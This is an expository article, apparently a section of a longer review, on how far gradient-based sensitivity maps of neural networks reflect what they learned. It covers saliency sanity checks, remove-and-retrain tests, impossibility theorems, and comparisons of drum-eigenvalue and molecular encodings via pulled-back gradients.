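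According to *Parametric Matrix Models for Emulation in Nuclear and Many-Body Physics* (2026), general-purpose models in practice use a more efficient form whose outputs also depend on the eigenvectors. With this form, Cook and colleagues got the lowest error on 15 of 17 regression problems. But the size of Aᵢ alone no longer limits how fast the output can change, because an eigenvector can turn very quickly when two eigenvalues come close together.

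## Testing whether a map reflects what the network learned

Unlike eigenvalue problems, most prediction problems have no formula for the true derivative, so researchers who map an image classifier have to rely on indirect tests. The main risk is that a map looks convincing for reasons unrelated to training. If a map outlines a bird, the network may recognise birds by their outline, or the photograph may just have a sharp edge there.

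### Randomising the weights or the labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a map reflects what a network learned. The first replaces the trained parameters with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. Everything the network learned is in those parameters, so a map that barely changes cannot show what the network learned. The second test shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network learns nothing useful about how images relate to labels and does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

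The researchers ran the weight test on a large photograph classifier and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from output to input, and also one at a time. They compared maps mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Method | How it differs from the plain gradient | Result |
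|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | | Changes substantially in both tests |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer | Changes in both tests |
| Guided backpropagation | Sets negative derivatives to zero at each max(0, ·) unit during the backward pass | Almost unchanged by random weights; still highlights the digit after label shuffling |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline | Signs become random, but the picture still resembles the input |

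In the last row, the digit keeps its outline because zeros in the input remain zeros in the product. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the gradient with random numbers.

They also showed that a convolutional network can trace edges without any training. In a network with one convolutional layer of max(0, ·) units whose outputs are added up, the derivative with respect to a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform region, so the derivative changes only near an edge. A picture of a drum in zeros and ones is uniform except at the rim, which is also where the exact sensitivity of a fixed-edge drum lies. A map that highlights the rim is therefore weak evidence of learning. Better evidence would be the right variation along the rim, such as a peak at the middle of each side of a square and almost nothing at the corners.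 The map of an untrained network with the same architecture would show how much of the pattern is present before training.

Passing these tests does not make a map correct. If someone added an arbitrary function of the weights to every gradient, the resulting maps would be wrong, but they would still change when the weights did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also argues that the outcome of the weight test depends on the data. It uses images with more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other. One likely reason for the different outcome is that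 in an image with a single object, a good map and an edge detector highlight much the same pixels.

The weight test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds little similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and they could still highlight the wrong regions.

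### Removing pixels and retraining

Another test checks whether the pixels a map ranks highest carry the information needed for the task. Blanking the other pixels and rerunning the network is unreliable, because the network was not trained on such damaged images and may fail for that reason alone. The remove-and-retrain method, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead trains a new network on the damaged images. By that measure, the plain gradient ranked pixels no better than chance.

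Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, refined the method into a score called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their derivatives.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%.
3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
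4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A random ranking scores 0 on average. A negative score means the pixels with the smallest derivatives were more useful than those with the largest.

With 20% of the pixels kept, three common convolutional architectures scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points. After adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to cause as much error as possible, all three scored about 15. Two other convolutional networks had negative scores whenever the researchers kept less than about 40% of the pixels. However, a simpler network for recognising house numbers had positive scores throughout, even with ordinary training.

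The comparison assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues name as its major limitation. It also fails on redundant data. If every pixel gives the same information about the label, both halves of the ranking are equally useful and the score is 0 for any map. The masks may also reveal the label through the positions of the removed pixels, because the network's gradients determine which pixels are kept. Replacing the removed pixels with random noise instead of zeros did not change the results, but this does not completely rule out the problem.

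DiffROAR also tests whether pixels are informative, which a derivative does not measure. A low score is therefore a good reason not to read a gradient as a ranking of useful pixels, but it does not show that the derivatives are inaccurate.

### Planted features

Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, so that they would know which pixels matter instead of guessing. Each image has two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the label. The digit is in the top block in half of the images and in the bottom block in the rest.

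The trained networks were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

When Shah and colleagues always put the digit in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only that block. The gradients had therefore highlighted the bottom block in the first dataset because digits appeared there in other images. Shah and colleagues call this "feature leakage", and they also found it in integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and three other methods.

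For example, suppose an image has five pixels, one of which is +1 or −1 and the rest 0. The label is the sign of the non-zero pixel. Two possible scores are the sum of the five numbers and the sum of their cubes. They agree on every image in the dataset because 1, −1 and 0 are their own cubes. The table compares the two scores on the image (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

| Score | Output | Input gradient | Lowest output if every number can shift by 0.35 |
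|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | −0.75 |
| Sum of cubes | 1 | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 |

The plain sum responds equally to all five places, because a positive number in any of them would count towards a positive label. Its gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but a reader who uses it to locate the evidence in this image will be wrong about four of the five places. Shah and colleagues prove that a simple network, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units, can learn a function with this property. The derivative of the network's loss is equally large at every place where a digit can appear and zero everywhere else.

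The last column suggests why adversarial training helps. Small shifts in all five places can turn the plain sum negative but leave the sum of cubes positive, so training against such shifts would penalise the plain sum. In an experiment on data of this kind, with shifts of up to 0.35, adversarial training produced gradients concentrated on the right place. But, as with training on noisy images, the cleaner map describes a different network from the original. In the tests with real photographs, the adversarially trained network was also less accurate on undamaged images.

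The correct derivative is easier to define for energy levels than for digit labels. A potential with an extra bump has true energy levels wherever the bump is, so a large derivative may be correct even in a place where the potential was flat in this example. An image with half a digit in each block has no correct label, so nobody can say what the derivative should be between the two kinds of image.

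### Class scores and the softmax function

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Many maps, including the main ones in Shah and colleagues' experiments, show the gradient of a score. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that this gradient can be almost anything.

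Adding the same number to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the number is different for each input. Suppose the scores for two classes are 2x₁ and 0. Adding 10x₂ to both gives 2x₁ + 10x₂ and 10x₂. The probabilities are the same as before, but the gradient of the first score has changed from (2, 0) to (2, 10). A map of this gradient now shows x₂ as more important than x₁, although x₂ has no effect on the classification.

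*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on a standard photograph classifier. After a change to the classifier that left its probabilities the same, GradCAM maps of the score for "soccer ball" highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while maps of the probability did not change.

Taking the gradient of the probability removes the ambiguity, but such maps fade when the network is confident. Using the difference between two class scores avoids both problems. In the example, the difference is 2x₁ both before and after the change, with gradient (2, 0), and it does not level off as the probability approaches 1. Its map is narrower in scope, showing only what would make the image more like one class than the other.

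Ordinary training does not reward adding such a function, so it is puzzling that the score gradients of trained networks often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also contain information about how typical an image is of its class, and that this information, which classification does not need, gives the maps their structure. To test this, they trained networks with an extra term that favoured score gradients pointing towards more typical images. The maps became less noisy, but accuracy on a 100-class dataset fell from 78.0% to 72.2%.

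In one experiment, they replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest with the image's average value and measured how well an ordinary network still classified the images. Maps from the specially trained networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. A map can therefore do well on a removal test because it reflects which pixels matter in photographs generally, even if it comes from another network.

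The softmax ambiguity does not explain all the earlier failures. Shah and colleagues repeated the DiffROAR test on two networks using gradients of the loss, which stay the same when a common function is added to all the class scores. They again found negative DiffROAR scores when they kept few pixels.

A network that predicts an eigenvalue does not have this freedom, because its output is the prediction. Adding 10x₂ to a predicted energy level makes the level wrong by 10x₂. The network would have this freedom if it were trained only on the gaps between levels, which experimenters measure from the light an atom emits. It could then shift all ten levels by any function of the potential without penalty, and only the maps of the gaps would be meaningful. Even a network trained on the levels themselves can have small ripples in its output, or errors in directions that the training data do not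 cover.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at questions about how a network would respond to a change. The theorems apply to methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the shares of all the inputs add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline.
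- A method is linear if, whenever a function is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input gets the share it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The plain gradient is not complete, so the main theorem does not apply to it.

When a function has only one input, completeness alone causes the problem. The three functions in the table all equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method must give x a share of 1 for each function.

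| Function | Share of x | Slope at x = 1 | Effect of raising x slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 | No change |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

The main theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Suppose a user wants to tell from an input's share which of two ways the network behaves near the example, such as whether its output rises or falls. Any decision rule has a success rate for each behaviour. By the theorem, the two rates that a rule can guarantee add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

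The guarantee has to hold for every function the network could represent. The theorem assumes that the baseline extends beyond the neighbourhood in question, and that the network is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with a piecewise-linear shape outside it. The result fails for linear models because most attribution methods describe them correctly. The theorem does not rule out that training tends to produce functions for which the shares are informative.

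Bilodeau and colleagues answer this last objection with a proof and an experiment. The proof covers functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For suitable baselines, the share at x = 1 has the wrong sign in at least a quarter of cases. In the experiment, they trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether five methods could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing.

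The paper proves that if the changes to the inputs are small enough, the plain gradient separates the inputs that noticeably affect the output from those that do not, without error. Complete and linear methods still fail at this task, because the shares they assign to inputs depend on the function's behaviour at the distant baseline.

The positive result does not extend to larger changes. In the experiments, gradients sometimes beat SHAP and integrated gradients on tables of data, but on images every method, including the gradient, was comparable to guessing. For questions about changes of a definite size, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the network again. Trying 20 values at each of the 101 points of one of Ogure's potentials would take 2,020 forward passes, which is practical for a single map.

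Other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that one group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail, even for very simple functions, and proposes giving credit to groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, the functions 2x₁ and 2x₂ make the same predictions when the two inputs are always equal, but a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for the first function and x₂ first for the second. A single ranking for both must be wrong about one of them or leave the inputs tied. This limits what anyone can say about all accurate networks together, such as those from repeated training runs, but the gradient of a particular network still has a definite value.

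Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, measures stability instead, by recording how much a gradient changes when a little random noise is added to the input. Katende reports that a mild penalty on the network's matrices during training made gradients considerably more stable. The singular values of the Jacobian correlated only weakly with the instability of individual examples. Stability is a poor substitute for correctness, because a map that is the same for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Near a crossing of two energy levels, a tiny change in the potential makes the correct maps change places, so a stable map would be wrong there.

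These tests can currently show that a map fails to reflect what the network learned, but passing them isn't proof that it does. A gradient from ordinary backpropagation accurately measures how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, and the disputes are about what else readers can infer from it.

### Using maps to find hypotheses

A map that isn't fully trustworthy can still be useful if someone can independently check the idea it leads to. The best-known example comes from knot theory. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* describes a search for a link between two kinds of numbers that mathematicians use to tell knots apart, one from the geometry of the space around the knot and the other from algebra. The researchers trained a network to predict an algebraic number, the signature, from a list of geometric ones. The network succeeded, which showed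 that they were related but not how.

The network's gradients pointed to a few of the geometric quantities. These describe the surface of a tube around the knot, which unrolls into a parallelogram. One side, of length λ, corresponds to a path along the knot, and the other, a complex number μ, to a path once around the tube. According to DeepMind (2021), whose researchers worked with the mathematicians, this guided Marc Lackenby to a new quantity, the natural slope:

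slope = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|²

Here Re(μ) is the real part of μ. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from a rectangle, and it is close to twice the signature. For one knot with 12 crossings, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.284 + 0.515i, which gives a slope of −18.6. The signature is −8, and twice that is −16.

The formula also shows that taking a plain average of the gradients over many knots could have hidden the clue, because derivatives with opposite signs could cancel. For this knot, raising Re(μ) lowers the slope at a rate of about 10.5. For the simpler stevedore knot, with λ = 3.93 and μ = 0.724 + 1.016i, raising Re(μ) increases the slope at a rate of about 0.8.

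Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, then proved that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is less than

c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

for some constant c. The volume is that of the space around the knot, and the injectivity radius is small if this space contains a very short loop. A simpler bound, proportional to the volume alone, might have seemed plausible, since the radius is rarely very small in practice. Davies and colleagues showed that it is false by constructing a sequence of knots that breaks it. Neither the network nor its gradients could have settled this, because the exceptions are uncommon. The theorem stands whether or not the gradients were accurate, and a misleading map would have cost the mathematicians only time.

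Physics can provide a similar check for networks that estimate a star's chemical composition from its spectrum, the brightness of its light at thousands of wavelengths. Each element absorbs light at wavelengths known from laboratory measurements. More sodium darkens two strong lines near 589.0 and 589.6 nanometres, so the map for predicted sodium content should have negative entries there. Sensitivity at other wavelengths can be legitimate, because temperature also affects the depth of the lines and the network has to account for it. But strong sensitivity at iron lines would be suspicious. Stars rich in iron are usually rich in sodium too, so a network can predict sodium fairly well from iron lines and then fail on an unusual star.

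A model of the star's atmosphere makes the check numerical. Suppose that one extra unit of sodium changes the brightness at the two sodium lines by −0.4 and −0.2. If the predicted sodium is to rise by one unit as well, then to first order the map's entries s₁ and s₂ must satisfy

−0.4s₁ − 0.2s₂ = 1

Entries of −2 and −1 at the sodium lines pass the test because they give 1. A network that takes half of its estimate from iron lines might instead have entries of −1 and −0.5 there, which give only 0.5. Its estimate would then reflect only half of any change in sodium that was not matched by a change in iron, and a test on ordinary stars might not reveal this fault.

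## Comparing networks that receive different encodings

The sodium test multiplies each entry of a map by the change that extra sodium causes in that input, then adds the products. The same calculation lets us compare networks that receive different encodings of one object. We can't compare their maps directly. One network's map of a drum may have thirty entries, one per Fourier coefficient of the outline, while another's has 4,096, one per pixel. Even if the maps were the same size, their entries would describe sensitivity to different inputs.

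### The pulled-back gradient

Let s be the list of numbers that describes the object, such as the length of a string or the positions of a drum's corners. The encoding is a function φ that turns s into the network's input, r = φ(s), and the network computes g(r). The raw gradient ∇g shows how the output responds to each number in r. The chain rule converts it into the response to each number in s:

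pulled-back gradient = J_φᵀ∇g

Here J_φ is the Jacobian of the encoding, which contains the rate at which each number in r changes with each number in s. To get the entry for one number in s, we multiply the rate at which each rⱼ changes with that number by the slope of the output along rⱼ, and add up the products.

The first eigenvalue of a string of length L is π²/L². Suppose three networks predict this eigenvalue perfectly from different inputs. The first network receives L. The second receives the peak of the torsion function, the solution w of −w″ = 1 that equals zero at both ends. For a string from 0 to L, the torsion function is w = x(L − x)/2, and its peak is L²/8. The third network receives the second eigenvalue, 4π²/L².

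| Input r | Prediction in terms of r | Raw gradient at L = 1 | Rate at which r changes with L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | π²/r² | −19.74 | 1 | −19.74 |
| Peak of the torsion function | π²/(8r) | −78.96 | 0.25 | −19.74 |
| Second eigenvalue | r/4 | 0.25 | −78.96 | −19.74 |

The networks make the same prediction for every string, but their raw gradients differ in size and sign. Their pulled-back gradients are equal because each is the slope of the same function of L. In general, two networks that agree on every object have equal pulled-back gradients, whatever their encodings.

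The outputs may need converting too. The Fourier network of de Villeroché and colleagues receives thirty coefficients of the outline, each divided by the mean radius, and returns the logarithm of the product of each eigenvalue and the drum's area. Neither the ratios nor the products depend on the drum's size, so the model satisfies the scaling rule by construction. But this also removes size from the raw map. At a disc, the correct raw gradient for the first eigenvalue is zero in all thirty entries, because the disc minimises the product of that eigenvalue and the area. Yet the eigenvalue falls by about 2% when the radius grows by 1%. This dependence appears only if we remove the area factor from the output and include the mean radius in s.

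### Directions outside the valid inputs

An encoding often contains more numbers than the object has independent ways to change. For example, suppose the encoding of a single number s is (r₁, r₂) = (s, 2s). A network that computes r₁ and one that computes r₂/2 both return s for every valid input, but their raw gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Since r₁ changes at rate 1 with s and r₂ at rate 2, the pulled-back gradients with respect to s are 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 and 1 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.

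A third network, 201r₁ − 100r₂, also returns s, and its raw gradient is (201, −100). Every valid input change is a multiple of (1, 2), so the data do not determine the slope in the perpendicular direction, (2, −1). Training can therefore leave any multiple of (2, −1) in the raw gradient.

The free part is much larger for images. The outlines in the Fourier model have 31 coefficients, including the mean radius, so they can change in 31 independent ways. De Villeroché and colleagues' other model receives three 64 × 64-pixel images, or 12,288 numbers. For a drum from the Fourier family, accurate predictions within that family determine the slope in at most 31 directions, leaving at least 12,257 free. Other kinds of drum in the training data constrain more directions, but far from all.

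If two networks share an encoding, we can instead project each raw gradient onto the valid directions. In the small example, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) both become (0.2, 0.4). The projected gradient has the same layout as the input, so we can still display it as an image, and it keeps all the sensitivity that a small change in an object could reveal. But it depends on the units of the inputs and can't be compared between encodings.

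The free part of a raw gradient is still a property of the network. For example, if a scanner adds random errors to the pixels of a drum's image, the raw gradient predicts their effect, but the pulled-back gradient does not.

### Three encodings of a drum

The mask, the signed distance and the torsion function (also known as the landscape function) differ in how far the effect of moving an edge spreads. The table shows the rate at which each encoded value at a fixed position changes as the right end of a string from 0 to 1 moves outwards. The mask has pixels 0.02 wide, and the value of the pixel containing the end is the fraction of that pixel the string covers. The signed distance is positive inside the string.

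| Position | Mask | Signed distance | Torsion function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 for an outward movement, 1 for an inward one | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.375 |
| At the end | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a perfect network, the raw gradient multiplied by the matching column and summed over all positions must equal −19.74. With the mask, only the pixel at the end contributes, so the gradient there must be −19.74/50, or about −0.39, and the other entries can have any value. With the signed distance, the entries to the right of the middle must add up to −19.74 but can be distributed in any way. With the torsion function, the whole string contributes, and the weights increase towards the moving end.

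A two-dimensional mask of covered fractions behaves in the same way. A small movement of the edge changes only pixels on the rim. Halfway along the side of a square drum of side 1, the exact sensitivity is −39.5 per unit length of edge. With pixels 0.02 wide, a rim pixel there should have a raw entry of about −39.5 × 0.02², or −0.016. If the network responds strongly to a slight change in a pixel in the middle of the drum, the response is neither right nor wrong, because no drum has a pixel there that is 97% covered. Setting that pixel to 0 gives a valid drum with a hole in it, but the change is too large for a derivative to describe.

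De Villeroché and colleagues object to the mask because the spectrum can change greatly when the mask barely changes. For example, cutting the square drum in half and holding the membrane still along the cut raises the lowest eigenvalue from 19.7 to 49.3. An ideal cut has no area, and a cut one pixel wide changes only 2% of the drum's pixels.

In the signed-distance encoding, moving a piece of the edge outwards changes the value at every point whose nearest edge point lies on that piece. These points form a strip at right angles to the edge. Inside the drum, the strip ends at a ridge, where another part of the edge is equally near. The values along the strip rise together, so no change to the drum's shape can alter the value at just one point. A correct map may therefore be brightest near the middle of the drum, although the exact sensitivity lies entirely on the edge.

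The signed distance has the opposite weakness, as the disc without its central point showed. Removing that point from a disc of radius 1 changes the distance everywhere within 0.5 of the centre, a quarter of the disc's area.

The torsion function w of a drum solves −Δw = 1 with w = 0 on the edge. Moving any part of the edge outwards raises w throughout the connected part of the drum it bounds. The change in w is harmonic, so its value at each point equals its average over any small circle around that point. Its values on the edge therefore determine its values inside, and changing the drum's shape cannot change w at only one interior pixel.

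Because every edge movement affects the whole interior, pulling a torsion map back to the edge might seem to require a separate calculation for each movement. One extra equation is enough. Let q be the raw gradient divided by the area of a pixel, and solve −Δp = q with p = 0 on the edge. The pulled-back sensitivity to an outward movement at an edge point is then

(∂p/∂n)(∂w/∂n)

where both slopes are in the outward direction. For a perfect network, it equals the exact sensitivity from Hadamard's formula. On the string, a network that uses only the torsion value at the middle has a raw entry of −78.96 there. This gives outward slopes of 39.48 for p and −0.5 for w at each end, and their product is again −19.74.

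Whether two networks differ also depends on which objects count as possible. For strings that always start at 0, a network could instead use only the torsion value at x = 0.25, with a raw entry of −157.9. When the right end moves outwards, this torsion value rises at a rate of 0.125, which gives the correct pulled-back sensitivity of −157.9 × 0.125 = −19.74. But when the left end moves outwards, the torsion value rises at a rate of 0.375, and the pulled-back sensitivity is −59.2 instead of −19.74, so the two networks differ if the left end can move.

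### Why torsion gave the smallest errors

De Villeroché and colleagues chose the torsion function because, when one drum lies inside another, similar torsion functions guarantee similar eigenvalues. By a theorem, the difference between the two drums' k-th eigenvalues is at most a constant times the integral of the difference between their torsion functions. Removing a point from a drum changes neither its torsion function nor its eigenvalues, while cutting the square drum in half lowers the peak of the torsion function from about 0.074 to 0.028.

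The researchers trained three architectures on the same 100,000 drums: their own convolutional model, DeepONet, and a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which transforms the image into waves and learns how to weight them. The table shows the mean relative error over the first ten eigenvalues.

| Architecture | Torsion function | Mask alone | Signed distance instead of torsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own model | 0.93% | 11.54% | 33.06% |
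| DeepONet | 1.47% | 11.57% | 45% |
| FNO | 2.33% | 14.71% | 54.68% |

With the mask alone, the errors were 6 to 12 times as large as with the torsion function. FNO and DeepONet also began to fit the training masks better than new ones after about 20 passes through the data. (The paper's abstract gives 4% for FNO, which doesn't match its table.) All three architectures ranked the encodings in the same order, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one architecture.

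The torsion function makes the task easier for the researchers' own model, which predicts the logarithm of the product of the first eigenvalue and the torsion function's peak, rather than the eigenvalue itself. This product is about 1.45 for a square, 1.40 for half a square and 1.45 for a disc, and it approaches 1.23 for a very long, thin rectangle, whereas the first eigenvalues in the dataset range from 1.88 to about 752. Dividing 1.4 by the peak would give a good first estimate of the eigenvalue for all these shapes, so the network would only have to learn a small correction.

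The model scales the torsion function to a peak of 1 before the network receives it, so a raw map with respect to the scaled image leaves out most of the first eigenvalue's dependence on size. The other two input images, a smoothed mask and the squared slope of the torsion function, are both calculated from the scaled torsion function. The three images therefore can't vary independently from drum to drum, and the network can distribute its sensitivity among them as freely as in the (s, 2s) example.

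Errors also increased with higher eigenvalues, rising in the Fourier model from 0.054% for the first to 0.237% for the tenth. These figures do not show that Fourier coefficients are a better encoding than torsion, because the Fourier model's 20,000 drums all had a single outline that could be drawn in polar coordinates, while the torsion model's dataset included drums with holes and drums in several parts. The torsion model's error was 0.29% for polygons, 2.33% for drums with holes and 2.55% for non-convex drums.

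The paper contains no sensitivity maps. Its evidence about gradients comes from shape design, where the signed distance again gave worse results than torsion. In one test, the researchers minimised a drum's second eigenvalue for a fixed area, which is lowest for a pair of equal discs. They started from two unequal ellipses and adjusted three numbers: the relative size and the two elongations. The ellipses became nearly equal and nearly round, and the predicted eigenvalue was 2.35% above the true minimum. This confirms that the pulled-back gradient was useful in those three directions. However, errors in the raw gradient could have cancelled in those directions and remained in others.

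### Molecules and the Coulomb matrix

Chemists face the same choice of encoding when they predict a molecule's atomisation energy, a measure of the energy stored in its bonds. Rupp, Tkatchenko and colleagues (2011), in *Fast and Accurate Modeling of Molecular Atomization Energies with Machine Learning*, introduced the Coulomb matrix, which has a row and a column for each atom:

M_II = 0.5 Z_I^2.4 and M_IJ = Z_I Z_J / |R_I − R_J|

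Z is the charge of the nucleus, which is 1 for hydrogen and 6 for carbon, and R is its position. The diagonal entries approximate the energies of free atoms, and the off-diagonal entries describe the repulsion between nuclei. Moving or turning the molecule doesn't change the matrix, but renumbering the atoms reorders its rows and columns. Rupp and colleagues therefore used the matrix's sorted eigenvalues, which don't depend on the numbering. Their kernel model had a mean absolute error of 9.9 kcal/mol on 7,165 small organic molecules.

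In *Learning Invariant Representations of Molecules for Atomization Energy Prediction*, Montavon, Hansen and colleagues compared the eigenvalues with two encodings that keep the whole matrix. The first sorts the atoms by the lengths of their rows. The second adds random noise to the lengths before sorting, which produces many differently ordered copies of each molecule. The table shows mean absolute errors in kcal/mol on the same 7,165 molecules.

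| Encoding | Kernel ridge regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 11.39 | 14.08 |
| Sorted matrix | 8.72 | 11.82 |
| Randomly sorted matrices | 7.79 | 3.51 |

Krykunov and Woo (2018), in *Bond type restricted radial distribution functions for accurate machine learning prediction*, quote errors of 4.3 for the sorted matrix and 10.0 for the eigenvalues. They suggest that the eigenvalues do worse because they contain less information. But Montavon and colleagues found that restoring the missing information reduced their neural network's error only from 14.08 to 11.82. Showing the network many orderings of the same matrix, which adds no information about the molecule, reduced it much further, to 3.51.

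The eigenvectors contain the information that the eigenvalues lack. Maciążek and Smilansky (2021) explain in *Can One Hear a Matrix?* that a spectrum determines a real symmetric matrix only up to rotations and reflections. To recover the matrix, they also use the spectra of its corner blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3 and so on, and some signs. For a matrix with n rows, that is n(n + 1)/2 eigenvalues in total, as many as the matrix has independent entries.

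Rupp and colleagues claimed that the eigenvalues encode every molecule uniquely. Moussa (2012), in *Comment on "Fast and Accurate Modeling of Molecular Atomization Energies with Machine Learning"*, pointed out that n atoms have 3n coordinates but only n eigenvalues, so 2n directions are lost. With three atoms, by this count, the lost directions are just the molecule's three translations and three rotations. With more atoms, they also include changes of shape. For acetylene, which has two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, Moussa found that the hydrogen atoms can move continuously around the carbon atoms without changing any of the four eigenvalues. Any model that receives only the eigenvalues must predict the same energy throughout this distortion.

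The loss is slightly greater, because moving atoms doesn't change the diagonal of the matrix, so the sum of the eigenvalues is fixed and at most n − 1 of them can vary independently. Even three atoms can therefore change shape without changing the eigenvalues. For example, three hydrogen atoms have the eigenvalues 1.3, 0.18 and 0.02 both at distances of 2.28, 2.28 and 3.13 bohr (a bohr is about 0.053 nanometres) and at distances of 2.80, 2.80 and 2.08 bohr. A continuous series of triangles with the same eigenvalues connects the two.

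These lost directions limit what a pulled-back gradient can show about training. If a change v of the object leaves the encoding unchanged, J_φv is zero, so every network with that encoding, trained or not, has zero pulled-back sensitivity along v. A molecule with 23 atoms, the largest in this dataset, can change shape in 63 independent ways, but its eigenvalues change under at most 22 of them. If a network with the eigenvalue encoding and a network with the full matrix disagree in the other 41 directions, the encoding alone may be the reason.

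How much this matters in practice depends on which shapes occur. In *Can one Hear the Shape of a Molecule*, Schrier (2020) generated 1,000 realistic shapes for each of 309 alkanes, which are chains and branched chains of carbon atoms surrounded by hydrogen. Suitable methods for identifying the molecule from a shape's eigenvalues were wrong for fewer than 1% of the shapes. Mirror-image molecules have identical eigenvalues, but the difference in their energies is exceedingly small. These results show that the eigenvalues usually identify the molecule, but not that they change whenever its shape does, which a derivative of the energy requires.

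The valid inputs in Schrier's data also vary mostly along a few directions. A decane molecule has 32 atoms (10 carbon and 22 hydrogen), and so 32 eigenvalues. For every version of decane, eight combinations of the eigenvalues were enough to describe 99% of the variation between shapes. Training on such shapes would leave a network's slopes in the remaining 24 directions almost undetermined.

Drums are the opposite case. A pentagon's five corners have ten coordinates, and moving or turning the drum accounts for three of them, so its shape or size can change in seven ways. Zhao and Fogler describe each pentagon by a hundred eigenvalues. Few different drums have identical spectra, but some changes to a drum have little effect on its spectrum. The average spacing of high eigenvalues depends mainly on the drum's area, with smaller corrections for its perimeter and corner angles. One of their network's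 less accurate predictions differed from the true drum by a triangle removed from one side and an equal triangle added to another, which left the area, perimeter and angles the same.

Encodings of a single atom's surroundings can have similar weak directions, in which moving the atoms barely changes the encoding. Two popular encodings stay almost constant along some sets of atomic arrangements, and *Comment on "Manifolds of quasi-constant SOAP and ACSF fingerprints"* (Pozdnyakov, Willatt and Bartok, 2022) links these sets to pairs of different arrangements that such encodings cannot distinguish. If an encoding changes by only 0.001 per unit of movement, the network needs a slope of 1,000 with respect to the encoding for its output to change by 1 per unit of movement.

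A network can classify molecules accurately even when its encoding discards their shape. Alday-Toledo, Bernal-Jaquez and colleagues (2022), in *Obtaining transferable chemical insight from solving machine-learning classification problems*, trained networks to sort 133,885 organic molecules into classes by thermodynamic properties such as enthalpy. One encoding was the sorted Coulomb matrix, with 435 numbers. Another was just five numbers, the counts of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine atoms. With a suitable training method, networks given the five counts classified over 90% of molecules correctly, almost as well as those given the matrix. Moving an atom doesn't change the counts, so for a network that receives only the counts, the pulled-back gradient with respect to the atoms' positions is exactly zero.

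### Comparing responses to physical changes

A pulled-back gradient still depends on how we describe the object. Measuring a string in centimetres instead of metres divides its entry by 100. A comparison is easier to interpret if it starts from definite physical changes:

1. Choose several changes to the object, each with a stated size, such as widening a drum by 0.01.
2. For each change v and each encoding, calculate J_φv, the resulting rate of change of the network's input.
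3. Multiply each number in J_φv by the matching entry of the network's raw gradient and add up the products. This gives the directional derivative, the rate at which the prediction changes along v.
4. Convert all outputs to the same quantity, then compare the directional derivatives with each other and with the exact sensitivity.

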